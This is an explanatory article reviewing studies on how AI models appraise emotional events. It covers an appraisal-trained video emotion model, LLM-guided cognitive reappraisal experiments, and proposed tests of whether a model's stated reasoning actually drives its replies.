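Training might help models appraise events better. In *From Surface to Depth*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason through appraisals before naming the emotion of a person in a video clip. They wanted to stop it from relying on surface cues and, for example, treating every raised voice as anger.

To create the training data, the researchers first had a model describe the scene, face, voice and words in each clip without using emotion words. GPT-5.4 then turned each description into a paragraph about goal congruence, coping potential, accountability, expectations about the future, arousal and action tendency, followed by one of eight emotion labels. Trained volunteers checked about a third of the 115,595 results against the original clips, and the researchers corrected those that failed. The final training set has 38,532 examples. Most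 appraisal theorists would count arousal and action tendency as parts of the emotional response, so these paragraphs partly describe the emotion before naming it.

The researchers trained the 3.1-billion-parameter model in three stages, first to connect images and sound with text, then to describe faces and voices in detail, and finally to write the appraisal paragraphs. In the last stage, they trained only the experts, which are small networks they had added to every other layer, and the routers, which choose two of a layer's four experts for each token. They left the rest of the model unchanged to preserve what it had learned about faces and voices.

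On 1,008 clips kept out of training, the model named the right emotion 71.4% of the time. The best of the other models, Qwen3-Omni, scored 63.1%, and GPT-5.2, which received no sound, scored 46.3%. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 43.8%.

The new model's appraisals were also closer in meaning to the human-checked references, scoring 70.6 out of 100 compared with 56.3 for GPT-5.2. This measure favours a model that has learned the references' format. The general-purpose models were asked only to explain why the person might feel that way, and they scored zero on any dimension they left out. In one of the three published examples, the new model's reasoning matches the reference almost word for word, which would be very surprising for a clip it had not been trained on. The paper may contain a mistake, or some test clips may also have been in the training data.

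Li, He and colleagues then varied parts of the design. Accuracy was 67.3% without the experts, 64.3% with experts only in the first half of the layers, and about 63% when the model lacked either the picture or the sound. But they did not train a version without the appraisal step, so these results do not show how much the appraisals contributed.

Their closest test used another model, AffectGPT. They trained one copy on appraisal paragraphs and another on ordinary descriptions of emotion for the same 115,595 clips. Across nine other datasets, the average score was 69.95 with appraisals and 68.91 with descriptions. The appraisal version did better on five datasets and worse on four. GPT-5.4 wrote the appraisals, while the descriptions date from 2025, so the small advantage could also come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable writer.

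It is also unclear whether the trained model uses the appraisals it states. In one example, a woman tells a court that someone comforted her. The reference answer describes a tense face and high arousal, and labels the emotion as fear. The model also answered "fear", but it described a relaxed face, limited coping, low arousal and withdrawal. In the study's data, low arousal and withdrawal are typical of sadness, so the model gave the right label despite stating appraisals that pointed to a different one.

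### Helping people see an event differently

A model can also use appraisals to help someone feel better. Cognitive reappraisal means changing an emotion by changing how one evaluates the event behind it. For example, someone who feels guilty about a break-up might come to see that both partners were responsible for the relationship.

In *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had psychologists write principles for changing six kinds of appraisal, including responsibility, control and coping. The principle for control encourages people to step back from what they can't change and focus on what they can. Three models then replied to Reddit posts from people seeking support. Four evaluators with postgraduate degrees in psychology rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply followed the relevant principle. The table shows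 the average ratings when the models addressed one appraisal at a time.

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the person reappraise | 3.88 | 6.25 | 4.36 |
| Identify the person's appraisal first | 4.69 | 5.31 | 5.50 |
| Follow the psychologists' principle | 7.31 | 7.81 | 6.50 |
| Do both | 7.12 | 7.69 | 6.71 |

Most of the improvement came from the principles. Identifying the appraisal first helped two models a little and made Llama worse, and it added almost nothing once a model had the principles. The exception was GPT-4 when it revised one reply to cover all six appraisals in turn, where its rating rose from 7.81 with the principles alone to 8.31 with both the principles and the appraisal step.

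These ratings partly measure how well a model follows instructions, because evaluators scored replies against the same principles the models had received. Replies by a psychology doctoral student averaged 5.79 and popular Reddit comments 2.75, but the Reddit users never received the principles. On empathy, a fairer comparison, GPT-4 with the principles scored 3.81 out of 5 and the student scored 3.79. The people who wrote the posts did not rate any replies.

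In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared reappraisals by GPT-4 and trained humans in a project with 3,740 participants. GPT-4's reappraisals were rated higher, including by people who had shared their own situation in a live conversation. Paying the humans for better reappraisals made them spend longer on the task, but GPT-4 still got higher ratings. Labelling a reappraisal as AI-generated lowered its rating, though not enough to put GPT-4 below the humans. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 did better on effectiveness, empathy and novelty in the studies with invented situations, but not on how specific its reappraisals were to the situation.

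In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote about something stressful, and GPT-4o rewrote each account in the first person from a more constructive point of view. Participants' negative emotion fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, but their feeling of having written the text fell by 1.93 and their sense that it reflected their current self fell by 1.29. The study had no control group, so some of the relief may have come from the passage of time.

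One participant couldn't visit his family because of his visa status. In GPT-4o's version of his story, he says he can find ways to stay connected and supported. He dismissed this as "empty talk" and said the text implied there were steps he could take when there were none. GPT-4o had overestimated his control, whereas models in the earlier studies of appraisal ratings tended to underestimate people's control. The direction of the error may depend on whether a model is describing a situation or offering encouragement.

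A chatbot can avoid guessing by letting the user do the reappraising. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) designed one that asks 11 questions and offers no advice or reinterpretation of its own. It first asks what happened and what the user thinks and feels about it, and later asks how treating the situation as a challenge instead of a threat would change their response. Among 100 employees of a technology company, stress about the situation fell by 0.29 points on a five-point scale. This study also had no control group, and some participants found the conversation scripted.

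### What would make the reasoning grounded?

People may rate a model's reply as empathetic even if the model got their situation wrong or its reasoning didn't affect the reply. The reasoning is grounded only if the appraisals the model states determine its reply and fit the particular person.

Researchers could test the first condition by editing a model's reasoning before it answers. In the example of the promotion, they could change "The user talked Priya into applying" to "Priya had already decided to apply". They would need to make the same edit to the message, or the model could take the original fact from there. The model should then infer less guilt. If it still infers guilt, it probably recognised the emotion some other way and wrote the appraisals to match. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the interview, should make no difference.

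CAREBench suggests that strong models would often pass. Claude and GPT-5.2 responded well when one person's reasoning was swapped for another's, which may be why their own poor reasoning hurt their performance so much. EmoLLaMA barely responded to the swap, and its own reasoning hurt its performance the least. Llama is an exception, since it responded weakly but its performance fell more than Claude's. Still, making a model depend more on its stated appraisals could make it less accurate unless the appraisals improve too.

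The second condition is harder to meet, because models tend to give the typical appraisal of an event. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) also found that models fail to capture how much people's appraisals differ. More reasoning can't recover a fact the user left out, so if the user hasn't said how Priya reacted, the model can only assume the usual reaction or ask.

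A useful experiment would therefore let a model ask one question before it answers. Researchers could collect accounts from people who experienced the same kind of event but appraised it differently, and compare three versions of the model: one that answers immediately, one that first writes its own appraisals, and one that asks the person about whichever appraisal it is least sure of. Each person would judge the answers about their own experience. If only the third version did better on people with unusual appraisals, the main obstacle would be missing information, which longer reasoning would do little to supply.
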